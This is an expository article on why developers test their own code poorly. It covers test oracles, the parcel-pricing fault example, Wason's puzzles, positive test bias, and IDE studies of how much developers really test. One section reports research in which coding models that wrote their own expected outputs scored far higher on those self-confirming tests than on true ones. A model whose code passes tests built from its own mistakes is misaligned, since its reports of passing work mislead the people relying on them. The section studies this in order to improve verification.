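# Developers testing their own code and independent verification

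## What a test is and where its expected answer comes from

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaves correctly. Programmers do much of this themselves, on code they have just written. They know the code and can often fix the bugs they find within minutes. But a programmer who has misunderstood what a program should do will write the wrong code, and may then write tests that the wrong code passes. Companies and government agencies have responded with independent verification, in which people who did not write the code check it, and with other rules about who tests, when, and on whose authority. The same problem now arises with language models that write both programs and tests. Understanding how any of these remedies could work requires knowing what a test consists of, and in particular who decides which output counts as correct.

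### A program with one fault

A specification states what a program should do, in prose or in formal notation. For example, a carrier's specification for a pricing program might be one sentence: parcels up to 20 kg cost 5 euros, and heavier ones cost 9. A programmer makes the easy mistake of reading "up to 20" as excluding 20 itself, and writes code that charges 5 euros if the weight is less than 20 and 9 euros otherwise. This contradicts the specification, because a parcel of exactly 20 kg is not heavier than 20 kg and so should not cost 9 euros.

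The mistake in the code is a fault. The program's wrong behaviour, such as charging 9 euros for a 20 kg parcel, is a failure. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody supplies the input that triggers it. The IEEE Computer Society's guide to the field, *SWEBOK v4* (2024), notes that testing reveals failures, but programmers have to find and remove the faults. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which covers the material for an entry-level certificate in software testing, starts one step earlier, with the human error that produces the fault (a "defect" in ISTQB's vocabulary). ISTQB lists tiredness, time pressure and poor training among the causes of error. It also counts mistakes in specifications and test scripts as defects, so a test can be faulty just as code can.

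A test case is an input together with the output that counts as correct. Running the test means feeding in the input and comparing what comes out with what should have come out. For the parcel program the comparison looks like this:

| Weight | Correct price | Price the program charges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 5 euros | 5 euros |
| 19.999 kg | 5 euros | 5 euros |
| 20 kg | 5 euros | 9 euros |
| 20.001 kg | 9 euros | 9 euros |
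| 30 kg | 9 euros | 9 euros |

The program fails on only one weight. If the carrier's scale reports whole grams up to 40 kg, that is one of 40,000 possible inputs, and a tester who drew 1,000 weights at random would have about a 2.5% chance of hitting it. The programmer may well try 5 kg and 30 kg to see both prices come out as intended. Both tests pass. They are positive tests, which are chosen to show that the program does what its tester believes it does.

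Experienced testers do better than chance here because they routinely try the values at and on either side of every limit, a technique called boundary value analysis. They could even run a program this small on all 40,000 weights, but realistic programs have far too many possible inputs for that. This is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, as quoted in *SWEBOK v4*, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

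### Levels of testing, and what each one compares

Testers check large programs at several levels. Unit testing exercises one part in isolation, such as the function that turns a weight into a price. Integration testing checks how parts work together. A correct pricing function can still return the wrong price if the scale sends it grams and it is written for kilograms. System testing exercises the whole product, from the order form to the invoice, and testers usually assess speed and security at this level too. *SWEBOK v4* adds acceptance testing, which the eventual users generally carry out or take part in before the product goes into service.

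At the unit level, the person who wrote the code typically tests it, so the developer who misread "up to" runs the first tests with the same misreading in mind. Other people join in at later levels, but they test a much larger piece of software, where a price that is wrong at a single weight is easier to miss.

Testing can also serve verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, or validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. If the carrier's trouble is bulky parcels rather than heavy ones, a program that correctly prices parcels by weight passes verification but fails validation. ISTQB calls it a fallacy to expect that fixing every defect and checking every requirement will make a system successful.

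Verification and validation used to be defined differently. In its standard for verification and validation plans, IEEE (1986), the engineers' professional body, defined verification as checking the products of each development phase against the requirements set in the previous phase. It defined validation as evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Both definitions compare the software with written documents, whereas validation now means checking it against what users need. The parcel fault is a matter for verification under both the old and current definitions, because the code contradicts the carrier's sentence. A programmer who tests the code against their own misreading of that sentence is not verifying it under either definition, because the test doesn't compare the code with the specification.

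### The oracle problem

After choosing 20 kg as an input, a tester still needs someone or something to decide whether 9 euros is the right price. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle. It can be a person, a stated expected value, a second program or a rule. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner recalls that he first learned to think of an oracle as the expected result itself, or as a reference program that generates expected results.

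The test oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a trustworthy judgement of whether a program's output is correct. Barr and colleagues point out in their survey that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with considerable success, but that none of those advances showed whether the program's outputs were correct.

The survey defines an oracle D as a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to the program and what the tester then observed, and returns true (acceptable) or false. Because it is partial, it may return no verdict on some records. Barr and colleagues compare D with an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which covers every case and is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it accepts everything that is correct. Suppose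 a test of the parcel program lists 9 euros as the expected price for 20 kg. This oracle is unsound because it accepts the faulty program's answer, and incomplete because it rejects a correct program's answer. Outside trivial cases G is unavailable, so testers can only compare one fallible source with another.

In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Many such programs are written to find answers that people do not already have, such as a digit of pi beyond those mathematicians have reached. By contrast, anyone who can read the price list can act as the parcel program's oracle, so the difficulty of the calculation cannot explain mistakes in its tests.

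### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the judgement. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person must decide. The way to judge the result for a 20 kg parcel differs considerably among the four.

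A specified oracle judges the program against a formal specification. For the carrier, this could be a pair of formulas: if weight ≤ 20 then price = 5, and if weight > 20 then price = 9. A lighter version is the assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer places inside the code and the computer checks as the program runs. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing, who also saw a need to separate the tester from the developer and proposed that the developer write the assertions and the tester check them. The carrier's formulas would expose the parcel fault if the person who translated the English sentence wrote ≤ and not <. If the programmer translated it, the formula contains the same misreading as the code. Most projects have no formal specification, and Barr and colleagues list this first among the obstacles to the approach.

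Derived oracles take the expected answer from another source, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or the program's own behaviour. In regression testing, programmers rerun old tests after a change, assuming that the previous version was right. If last year's parcel program also charged 9 euros at 20 kg, this year's program passes. A pseudo-oracle is a second program that a different team writes for the same task, perhaps in a different language. Barr and colleagues attribute the idea to Davis and Weyuker. Testers run both programs on the same input and investigate any differences in the output. The outputs at 20 kg will differ if the second team read "up to" correctly, but if that team made the same mistake, both programs will charge 9 euros.

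A metamorphic relation is a rule that must hold between several runs of the same program, so a tester can check it without knowing the correct answer for any of them. For a program that computes the exponential function, the results for a and −a must multiply to 1, so a tester can check the results for 0.3 and −0.3 against each other. The method can test programs that Weyuker would have called non-testable. Zhou and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, applied it to search engines. A query for pages that match either of two terms should return at least as many results as a query for one of the terms alone. For parcels, an obvious relation is that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one. This relation does not reveal the fault in the parcel program, because the price still rises once, from 5 to 9 euros, but one gram too early.

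Some tools, such as Daikon, derive rules from the program itself. Daikon runs a program on many inputs, checks a large set of candidate rules and keeps those that no run violated. The remaining rules describe what the program did, including any mistakes it made on those inputs. A person can remove the incorrect rules, but this is hard. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment by Staats and colleagues on Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred.

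Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the particular program. A program has nearly always failed if it crashes, freezes or writes outside its own memory. This makes fuzzing possible, which means running a program on random inputs and watching for such failures. Fuzzing finds many security holes, but it would never find the parcel fault, even if the random inputs included 20 kg, because the program returns a valid price.

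When none of these is available, a person looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. The survey mainly discusses how much effort this takes. Automatically generated tests tend to be long and full of meaningless text, and a tester has to understand each scenario before judging the result. Researchers have tried to shorten test cases and fill them with realistic words, and in one set of case studies human judges were faster and more accurate with readable text. A person can also misjudge the output for reasons that have little to do with effort.

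### Why testers write the answer down first

Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, gives as its first principle of testing that every test case must define the expected output. Myers argues that testers want to see a correct result, so they will probably mistake a plausible wrong answer for a right one unless someone has stated the correct output precisely before the program runs. He calls this "the eye seeing what it wants to see". The IEEE standard of 1986 also requires "predicted results" in its definition of a test case.

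The parcel program shows what the rule protects against. A tester enters 20 kg, sees 9 euros, recognises one of the two prices on the list and accepts the result. If the tester had first checked the specification and written down 5 euros, the mismatch would have been hard to overlook.

Automated tests can take their expected answers from the program they are meant to check. *SWEBOK v4* lists capture/replay tools among testers' standard tools. These record a program's inputs and outputs, then run the same inputs again with the recorded outputs as the expected answers. This is a reasonable way to notice unintended changes. But if the tester records the faulty parcel program, 9 euros becomes the expected price for 20 kg, and the test will pass for as long as the fault remains. Such a test is self-confirming, meaning that it passes because its expected answer comes from the code or from the same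 misreading as the code.

Writing the expected answer down first keeps the programmer from copying it from the output, but it doesn't correct the misreading. A programmer who believes that "up to 20" excludes 20 can write the expected price for a 20 kg parcel weeks before the program exists, and will still write 9 instead of the correct 5. The test then passes because the code and the expected answer are based on the same misunderstanding, even though 20 kg is the only one of 40,000 inputs that could expose the fault. The incorrect test also does some harm. When a colleague later corrects the code, the test fails for the first time, which gives the colleague a reason to suspect the correction.

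### The same question for coding models

A language model that writes programs can produce the code, the test inputs and the expected answers in one sitting, and developers who train it by reinforcement learning may reward it when code and tests agree. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' solutions scored up to 40% higher on the models' own test cases than on the true ones when the models had also written the expected outputs, but at most 5% higher when the models supplied only random inputs and correct programs supplied the outputs. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested a case very close to the parcel example. They fine-tuned a small model to read "at most n" as "less than n", let it write tasks and programs, and then repeatedly trained it on those of its own answers that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's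 own program, the key contained the misreading on every task they audited, and the model never got more than 3% of answers correct on questions where the two readings differ. When the key came from a program by the original model, which did not have the misreading, the model got 23% to 58% of those questions right after three rounds. The researchers had planted the misreading, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would develop one on its own. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found no misreadings when Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from precise specifications. Its programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests left some of the correct behaviour unchecked.

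## Why programmers choose tests that their code will pass

The programmer in the parcel example chose only two tests, 5 kg and 30 kg, both positive. Psychologists have studied this habit of choosing positive tests since 1960, mostly with puzzles unrelated to computers. Researchers who later watched people test software saw much the same habit, although they disagree about how to count it and what makes it worse.

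### Wason's number puzzle

For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. Each student tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

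Most people who see 2, 4, 6 think of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. After Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next two announcements were close variants. She found the rule on her fifth attempt, after 17 minutes, when she tried 1, 4, 9.

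None of her first four sets could have shown her that she was wrong. Numbers that go up by two always increase, so Wason was bound to say yes. A set that Wason would have rejected, such as 6, 4, 2, wouldn't have helped either, because "up by two" also excludes it. She needed a set that broke her rule but fitted Wason's, such as 2, 4, 7.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time. They had tried eight sets on average before announcing it, while the 22 who announced a wrong rule first had tried fewer than four. Wason also counted how often a student's later sets agreed or conflicted with each reason the student had given. The successful students averaged about 1.8 conflicts for every agreement, while the others had roughly one conflict for every four agreements. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

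Wason considered that the students might have assumed only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, because number-series puzzles usually have one right continuation. This could explain the 13 who announced a single wrong rule, ten of whom announced the right rule at their next attempt. It explains less well the nine who announced a second wrong rule after learning that other rules were possible.

Later writers took the puzzle as a demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's belief and to neglect evidence that could refute it. Wason didn't use the term in his 1960 paper, although software researchers often credit the paper with it.

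### The four cards

Wason's other well-known puzzle, the selection task of 1966, uses four cards with a letter on the front and a number on the back. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the claim that a card with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right answer is E and 7. A vowel on the other side of the 7 would disprove the claim, but the 4 can't disprove it, whatever letter is on the other side.

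The carrier's price list contains a claim of the same form: if a parcel weighs 20 kg or less, it costs 5 euros. Entering a light parcel is like turning over the E. Looking through the 5-euro invoices is like turning over the 4, and it can't reveal an overcharged customer. Checking the 9-euro invoices for parcels that weighed 20 kg or less is like turning over the 7, and it would sooner or later reveal the fault.

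People do much better when the story makes the violation obvious. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes a version set in a pub, where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Far more people then check the right cases, the beer drinkers and the under-age customers, because they know what breaking the rule would look like. A programmer testing new code often doesn't know what a failure would look like.

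### When positive tests still find errors

Klayman and Ha argued that much of what psychologists had labelled confirmation bias was a positive test strategy, in which people test a belief on cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Someone can do this while sincerely wanting to know whether the belief is wrong, and the answer can turn out to be no.

Whether a positive test can expose a mistaken belief depends on how the belief relates to the truth. In Wason's puzzle, the belief "up by two" is narrower than the true rule, so every positive test succeeds. If the true rule were instead "consecutive even numbers", "up by two" would be too broad. A positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would then expose the mistake, but negative tests, on sets that don't go up by two, never would. If the belief and the truth only partly overlap, either kind of test can reveal an error.

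People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, so Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to prove a belief wrong. Let P(t) be the share of all cases that truly have some property, and P(h) the share that the belief predicts will have it. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test refutes the belief, and z− the chance that a negative test does. If the belief is about the right size, so that P(h) equals P(t), then

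z+ = z− × (1 − P(t)) / P(t)

When the property is rare, meaning that P(t) is below one half, z+ is larger than z−. If the belief covers as many cases as have the property, it wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. But the wrongly included cases are in a smaller set, so a tester will come across them more easily.

For example, suppose the carrier issues 1,000 discount codes out of a million possible six-digit numbers. Its website also accepts 1,000 codes, but only 990 of them are genuine. The site will wrongly refuse a randomly chosen genuine code 1% of the time and wrongly accept a randomly chosen invalid code about 0.001% of the time. Positive tests are therefore the sensible choice for a tester who picks codes at random and cares equally about both mistakes.

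Testers often have reason to try invalid codes that are more likely than most to be wrongly accepted, such as expired ones. One wrongly accepted code may cost the carrier more than ten wrongly refused ones if somebody posts it online. Klayman and Ha also consider which error is worse. A personnel director who worries most about hiring an incompetent applicant should check the people judged competent, which is a positive test. A doctor who worries most about missing a case of a dangerous infection should check the people judged healthy, which is a negative test.

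The formula also fails if the belief covers too many or too few cases. In Wason's puzzle, the true rule, "increasing", covers about one in six of all possible sets, and the guess, "up by two", covers only a tiny fraction of those. The parcel programmer's belief leaves out a single weight. The programmer can't discover this by testing parcels that they expect to cost 5 euros, no matter how many they try.

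Whether a test counts as positive depends partly on how people describe the problem. In an experiment that Klayman and Ha recount, Tweney and colleagues named the sets that fitted Wason's rule DAX and all the others MED. People then tried to confirm both rules, and many more of them solved the puzzle. The carrier's two prices similarly prompt the programmer to try a heavy parcel as well as a light one, but that isn't enough here, because 30 kg is as uninformative as 5 kg. Wason also told his students whether each set fitted the rule, whereas a programmer who tries 20 kg may write down the wrong expected price.

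### Four positive tests for every negative one

Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues looked for the same habit in software testing. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tested software against its specification. Senior and graduate computer science students stood in for advanced testers. The participants tended to test only the behavior that the specification described.

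To classify the tests, the group sorted possible inputs into classes whose members a program should treat alike. A test was positive if its input came from a valid class and negative if it came from an invalid one. For the parcel program, 5 kg would be positive, while a weight of −3 kg or the word "heavy" would be negative. The revealing weight of 20 kg is also valid, so it would count as positive. A high share of positive tests therefore means that testers neglected invalid input, but it may be weak evidence of whether they tried the limits of valid input.

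Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993) reviewed this work in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* and reported about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who received no specification made one up and tested the program against it, still using mostly positive tests.

The group also varied how much the specification covered. The shortest version only sketched the program's features, a fuller one described what the program should do with valid input, and the fullest covered invalid input too. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found a strong preference for positive tests in every condition, though it was weaker among more expert testers and with more complete specifications. The evidence for the effect of specifications is less firm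 than the evidence for expertise, because only one of the two experiments by Teasley and colleagues supported an effect of specifications.

In another study, Leventhal and colleagues asked testers to talk aloud as they worked, and found that the specification shaped the ideas they tested. This suggests why a complete specification would help. If it states what should happen when someone enters a negative weight, a tester who merely works through the document will test one.

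The group's reports differ on how errors in the program affect the bias. The 1993 review lists the presence or absence of errors among the things that may reduce it, while the 1994 paper reports that errors sometimes increased it. One might expect a tester who finds one error to look for others, and so to run more negative tests. The researchers suspected that the mixed results were due to the kinds of software they had used.

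### Testing against the clock

Psychologists have found that people cling more to their first beliefs under time pressure, for instance when criminal investigators weigh witness statements. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined four experiments on whether the same happens to software testers. The original experiment, at the University of Oulu in Finland, involved 42 master's students, most with less than six months' testing experience. They received the requirements for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts, and wrote tests for it without running them. Half had 30 minutes and frequent reminders of the time, while the rest had an hour and no reminders.

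The experimenters called a test consistent if it checked something the requirements stated, and inconsistent if it checked something the requirements left open. If the requirements state only that a phone number field accepts digits, typing digits is a consistent test, and typing the + of an international prefix is an inconsistent one. If they also state that the field rejects letters, typing a letter becomes a consistent test, although Leventhal and colleagues would have called it negative. The two research teams' ratios therefore can't be compared directly.

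The Oulu students produced 371 usable tests and wrote significantly more consistent than inconsistent ones, even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think up inconsistent tests. The experimenters scored each student by taking the share of 18 possible consistent tests that the student had covered and subtracting the share of 50 possible inconsistent ones. All 42 students scored above zero, which the experimenters interpreted as bias.

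This score sets a harsh standard for the students. They wrote about nine tests each on average, and a student who wrote nine would have needed about seven inconsistent ones to score zero or less. A student with five consistent tests and four inconsistent ones scores about 0.2 and counts as biased. The plain counts of consistent and inconsistent tests are better evidence of a preference, and the difference between them was large. It is still debatable whether a tester with half an hour is wrong to start with what the customer asked for.

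Students given 30 minutes reported more pressure than those given an hour, with a median rating of 83 out of 100 against 55. They also wrote fewer tests, 174 against 197. But the two groups' tests did not differ significantly in how one-sided they were, and the average bias score was slightly higher among the students who had an hour.

However, when Salman and colleagues analysed the Oulu experiment together with three replications, they found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. This combined analysis deserves more weight because the Oulu experiment had only 21 students in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the results differed from site to site, and none of the site characteristics they examined explained why, so it is hard to predict how much a tight deadline would affect any particular team.

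Working testers also blame time pressure. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed twelve testers and identified twenty influences on whether they set out to confirm that the software meets its specification or to test beyond it. Time pressure pushed testers towards confirming and strengthened other influences that did the same. Experience and having project colleagues review their tests pushed them towards testing beyond the specification. Testers may be wrong about what influences them, but their accounts agree with the experiments on expertise and time pressure.

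### Bias scores and defects

If this habit lets faults through, developers who are more prone to it might leave more faults in their code. Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density*, looked for this link in a team at a large European telecommunications company. They gave the developers written and interactive tests based on Wason's two puzzles and turned the answers into several bias scores. They used the company's records to identify 124 groups of developers who had worked on the same files, then calculated each group's defect density, the share of its files that had defects.

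Together, the bias scores accounted for 42% of the variation in defect density, and Calikli and Bener expected the same model to explain about a third of the variation in new data. They concluded that the scores are "not direct indicators" of defect density, since many other things affect it, but called the results quite significant. *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013), a larger study, used five datasets from two Turkish companies to predict which parts of a program were defective. The bias scores alone predicted defects about as well as measurements of the code itself, or of how much developers had changed it.

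A survey of the field, *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), states that confirmation bias in testing increases production defects. That is a causal claim, but Calikli and Bener's data can only support an association. For instance, a manager may give the hardest files to particular people, whose code would then have more defects whatever their scores. The 124 groups also came from a single team, so many of them probably share members and can't count as 124 separate pieces of evidence. The 42% measures the fit of all the scores together, so it doesn't show whether a more biased score went with more defects or fewer.

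It is also unclear what the scores measure. Calikli and Bener widened the definition of confirmation bias to include not knowing how to make code fail, so a low bias score may reflect skill as much as an open mind. In related work, they found less bias among people with better logical reasoning, but no effect of experience in development or testing. They didn't examine the developers' tests or how much testing the developers had done, which developers can misjudge. The data support using puzzle scores as one clue to where defects are likely, but don't show that one-sided testing caused the defects.

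### Authors and other testers

Most participants in the testing experiments tested somebody else's program. The Oulu students had not helped write MusicFone. Leventhal and colleagues controlled whether the programs in their experiment contained errors, so the testers had presumably not written them. The testers interviewed in 2022 worked in dedicated test teams, and the study excluded testing by developers. Calikli and Bener did study developers, but they based their argument that developers test in a one-sided way on Teasley's experiments with testers and on the assumption that testing one's own code encourages confirmation.

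In a small 2011 experiment, reported in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark asked 14 master's students to write a program that calculates bowling scores and their own tests for it. A test was positive if it checked a stated requirement and negative if it used the program in a way that the requirements didn't cover. The students wrote about twice as many positive tests (146) as negative ones (71).

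All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on everyone's code. The positive tests failed 226 times, or about 1.5 times each. The students had written fewer negative tests, but those failed 348 times, or about 4.9 times each. In the discount-code example, by contrast, positive tests were more likely to find a bug. The students weren't choosing inputs at random, and they had presumably written their programs with the stated requirements in mind, so mistakes were more likely in situations the requirements left out.

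These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of negative tests. If the same mistake appears in ten programs, one test can fail ten times. Where the requirements don't cover a case, whoever writes the test has to decide what the right answer is, so some failures may come from disagreements between students about what the program should do.

Čaušević and colleagues had no group of outsiders test the same programs, so their experiment can't show whether people test their own code more one-sidedly than outsiders would. Their ratio of two to one is lower than Leventhal's four to one, but that doesn't mean people are less biased when testing their own code, because the two groups of researchers counted differently.

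Programmers may do worse when they test their own code. Psychologists distinguish between people who favour a belief because they want to keep it and people who favour it with nothing at stake. Wason's students had little reason to care whether the rule was "up by two", but programmers may take pride in their code and have a deadline to meet. They may also repeat a misreading in their tests, as the parcel programmer did. Giving the program to somebody else can remove the pride and may remove a misreading. But the four-to-one ratio came from people who apparently had no code of their own to defend, so a new tester is likely to have the same preference for positive tests.

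### Language models show a similar preference

Language models also tend to look for confirmation in Wason's puzzle. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models three numbers and asked them to discover a hidden rule. The models often proposed sets of numbers that fitted their current guess. Telling them to try to prove the guess wrong raised the average rate at which they discovered the rule from 42% to 56%. The researchers then trained models to do this without being told. The improvement carried over to correcting mistakes in mathematics and to a different puzzle, the Blicket test, in which the player works out which objects set off a machine.

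There is less evidence on software tests. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, by Salman, Waseem and colleagues (October 2025), presented preliminary experimental evidence that ChatGPT 4.0 shows the same bias when it designs tests from requirements. The researchers proposed countering it with several cooperating AI agents but hadn't yet tested the idea. Much stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT 4.0, and they may behave differently. As with the Oulu students, a preference for consistent tests could also be a reasonable response to the task, since it makes sense to start with what a requirements document states when writing tests from it.

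## How much developers think they test and how much they do

Programmers who know they favour positive tests could compensate by testing more, or by relying on the techniques that help them find the most faults. To do either, they need to know how much they test and how well. Several studies have compared people's beliefs about their own testing with records of what they did.

### How WatchDog measured testing

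Most programmers work in an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor that can also run programs and tests. For *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (2015), Beller, Gousios and colleagues used a plug-in called WatchDog to record what programmers did in Eclipse, a popular Java IDE.

Eclipse sent WatchDog a signal whenever the programmer scrolled, typed, switched files or ran a test. There could be hundreds of these a minute, so WatchDog grouped them into intervals, each with a type, a start and an end. Scrolling through a file opened a reading interval, and more scrolling prolonged it. Typing in another file closed that interval and opened a typing interval. An interval also closed after 16 seconds without activity, so the totals excluded breaks and some of the time programmers spent thinking.

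WatchDog then labelled a Java file as test code if it used a testing framework, such as JUnit, or had "test" in its name or folder path, and as production code otherwise. This rule overcounts test files because it includes helper files that contain no tests.

The share of time spent on testing was the time developers spent reading and typing in test files, divided by the time they spent doing so in test and production files together. If the parcel programmer types in the pricing code for 60 seconds and in a test for 20 seconds, testing takes 25% of the time. Waiting for tests to finish didn't count, but this hardly matters, because half of all test runs finished within about half a second. Testing by hand, such as starting the parcel program and entering 20 kg, didn't count either.

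When programmers registered a project, the researchers asked them to estimate how much of their time they spent on testing. The programmers answered by moving a slider between production code and tests.

### Two studies with similar results

The 2015 study covered 416 developers between November 2014 and March 2015. They had Eclipse open for 24,255 hours in total, which the researchers converted into 13.7 years of work at 1,770 hours a year. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) was a much larger study that extended the recording to two and a half years and added the editors IntelliJ, Android Studio and Visual Studio. The Visual Studio data covered C# and came from a different plug-in, which had no survey.

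| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 416 | 2,443 |
| Projects | 460 | 3,508 |
| Recorded work | 13.7 years | 161 years |
| Projects with any recorded work on tests | 43% | 43% |
| Developers who ran a test in the editor | 16% | about 15% |
| Testing time, as guessed | 48% | 49% |
| Testing time, as measured | 25% | 28% |

Even in projects with tests that the editor could run, developers ran none in 85% of sessions in the first study and 92% in the second. In sessions where they did run tests, they ran them about 21 times in the first study and 15 in the second.

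The researchers also looked for test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code that must pass it. They defined it as a sequence of recorded events: a test passes, the programmer edits the test, it fails, the programmer edits the production code, and the test passes again. Ten developers matched this strict pattern at least once in the 2015 study and 43 did in the 2019 study, about 2% each time. The shares rose to 8% and 6% under a looser pattern that allowed programmers to skip test runs whose result they already knew. In the 2015 study, developers had said they used test-driven development in 93 projects, but it appeared in the recordings for only 12 of them. In the 2019 study, it appeared in 47 of the 574 projects where developers had said they used it.

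The second study includes the first study's data, so it does not independently confirm the first. But it has about six times as many developers, 90% of whom used Eclipse, so it is good evidence that the Eclipse results were not a fluke of the first few months.

### How large the overestimate is

Developers probably overestimate their testing by less than the nearly twofold gap that Beller and colleagues reported. The 48% figure in the 2015 study was weighted toward developers who had recorded more hours. When the researchers compared the guess with the measurement for each project, the average overestimate was 14 percentage points.

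The 2019 averages are inconsistent. The average guess was 44% in Eclipse, 36% in IntelliJ and 27% in Android Studio, the only editors with a survey. A plain average of these guesses can't reach 49%, so that figure must come from some other weighting or from an error. The Eclipse figures are easier to interpret, since users guessed that they spent 44% of their time on tests and actually spent 27%, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.6. The project-by-project figures for 2015 imply about the same factor.

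On average, IntelliJ users were about right about the share of their time they spent on tests, although individual guesses were often far off in both directions. Android Studio users underestimated it by an average of 23 percentage points. These results come from only 67 IntelliJ projects and 20 Android Studio projects.

The measured share also depends on how one averages. Testing took 11% of all recorded hours in the 2019 data, but a tenth of the users supplied 80% of that data, so the figure mostly describes them. The same method puts testing at 1.5% of IntelliJ users' time and 40% of Visual Studio users' time, which the researchers found implausible. They preferred the average across projects, which was 28%. As a check, they took the same number of sessions from each of 181 frequent users and got 26%.

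The guesses may be a poor measure of what developers believed. The slider started at 50%. Developers had to move it before they could continue, but people's estimates tend to stay close to a suggested value. Many will also have heard that testing takes half of development time, a rule of thumb from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks was describing whole projects, including the work of people other than programmers. Developers also made their guess when they registered, before WatchDog had recorded anything, so it was partly a forecast.

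### What the recordings left out

The researchers recruited volunteers through magazine articles, conference talks, prize draws and messages to some 16,000 Java programmers, and advertised WatchDog's reports on testing habits. People who care about testing were probably more likely to sign up, and participants may have tested more because they knew WatchDog was recording them. Beller and colleagues argue that both effects would mean the true amount of testing is even lower than they measured.

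Tests run outside the editor would have the opposite effect. WatchDog couldn't detect tests that a programmer started from the command line, or that a server ran automatically after the programmer submitted a change. The developers of Eclipse itself leave some tests to such a server because running them locally would make their machines unusable. The finding that about 85% of developers never ran a test therefore applies only to the editor, and some of those who seemed not to practise test-driven development may have been running their tests elsewhere. This affects the time figures less, because WatchDog recorded programmers reading and writing tests in the editor wherever the tests ran.

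Some developers also appeared to test little because WatchDog had recorded little of their work. In the 2019 study, WatchDog found JUnit tests in only 43% of the projects whose developers said they had them, but the figure was 73% among the 181 frequent users. Among these users, 6% rather than 2% matched the strict pattern of test-driven development, and 22% rather than 6% matched the looser one. They were more experienced than the rest, which may explain part of the difference.

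The hardest question is what counts as testing time. When a test fails, the programmer may have to search the production code for the fault. Many programmers would call this testing, but WatchDog counted it as production work. After a failed test, developers first read test code about half the time and production code about a fifth of the time. (The 2015 paper reported that they most often read production code first, because the researchers had swapped two labels in their analysis, an error they corrected in 2019.) Eclipse users' average guess of 44% would be correct if they thought of just under a quarter of their time in production code as testing.

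The survey asked specifically about automated tests, so developers had less reason to count time spent trying out the program by hand. But the researchers didn't ask whether developers had counted time spent looking for faults. The recordings are therefore evidence that developers spend much less than half their time on test code, but weaker evidence that they are mistaken about their own work.

### Choosing the wrong technique

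Developers who know how much they test may still misjudge which kind of testing works for them. For *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness* (2020), Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues taught final-year computer science students in Madrid three ways of finding faults. In equivalence partitioning, the tester groups inputs that the program should treat alike and tries one from each group. In branch testing, the tester studies the code and chooses inputs that make each decision go both ways. In code reading, the tester works out what the code does without running it.

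Each student applied all three techniques, each to a different program of a little over 200 lines. The researchers had seeded each program with seven faults, and each technique could reveal all seven. They ran the students' tests themselves to measure the share of faults the tests triggered, and for code reading they counted the faults students correctly reported. Then they asked the students which technique had found the most defects.

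Of the 23 students who answered, 11 named the wrong technique. On average, the technique they named had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one, and for one student the gap was 86 points.

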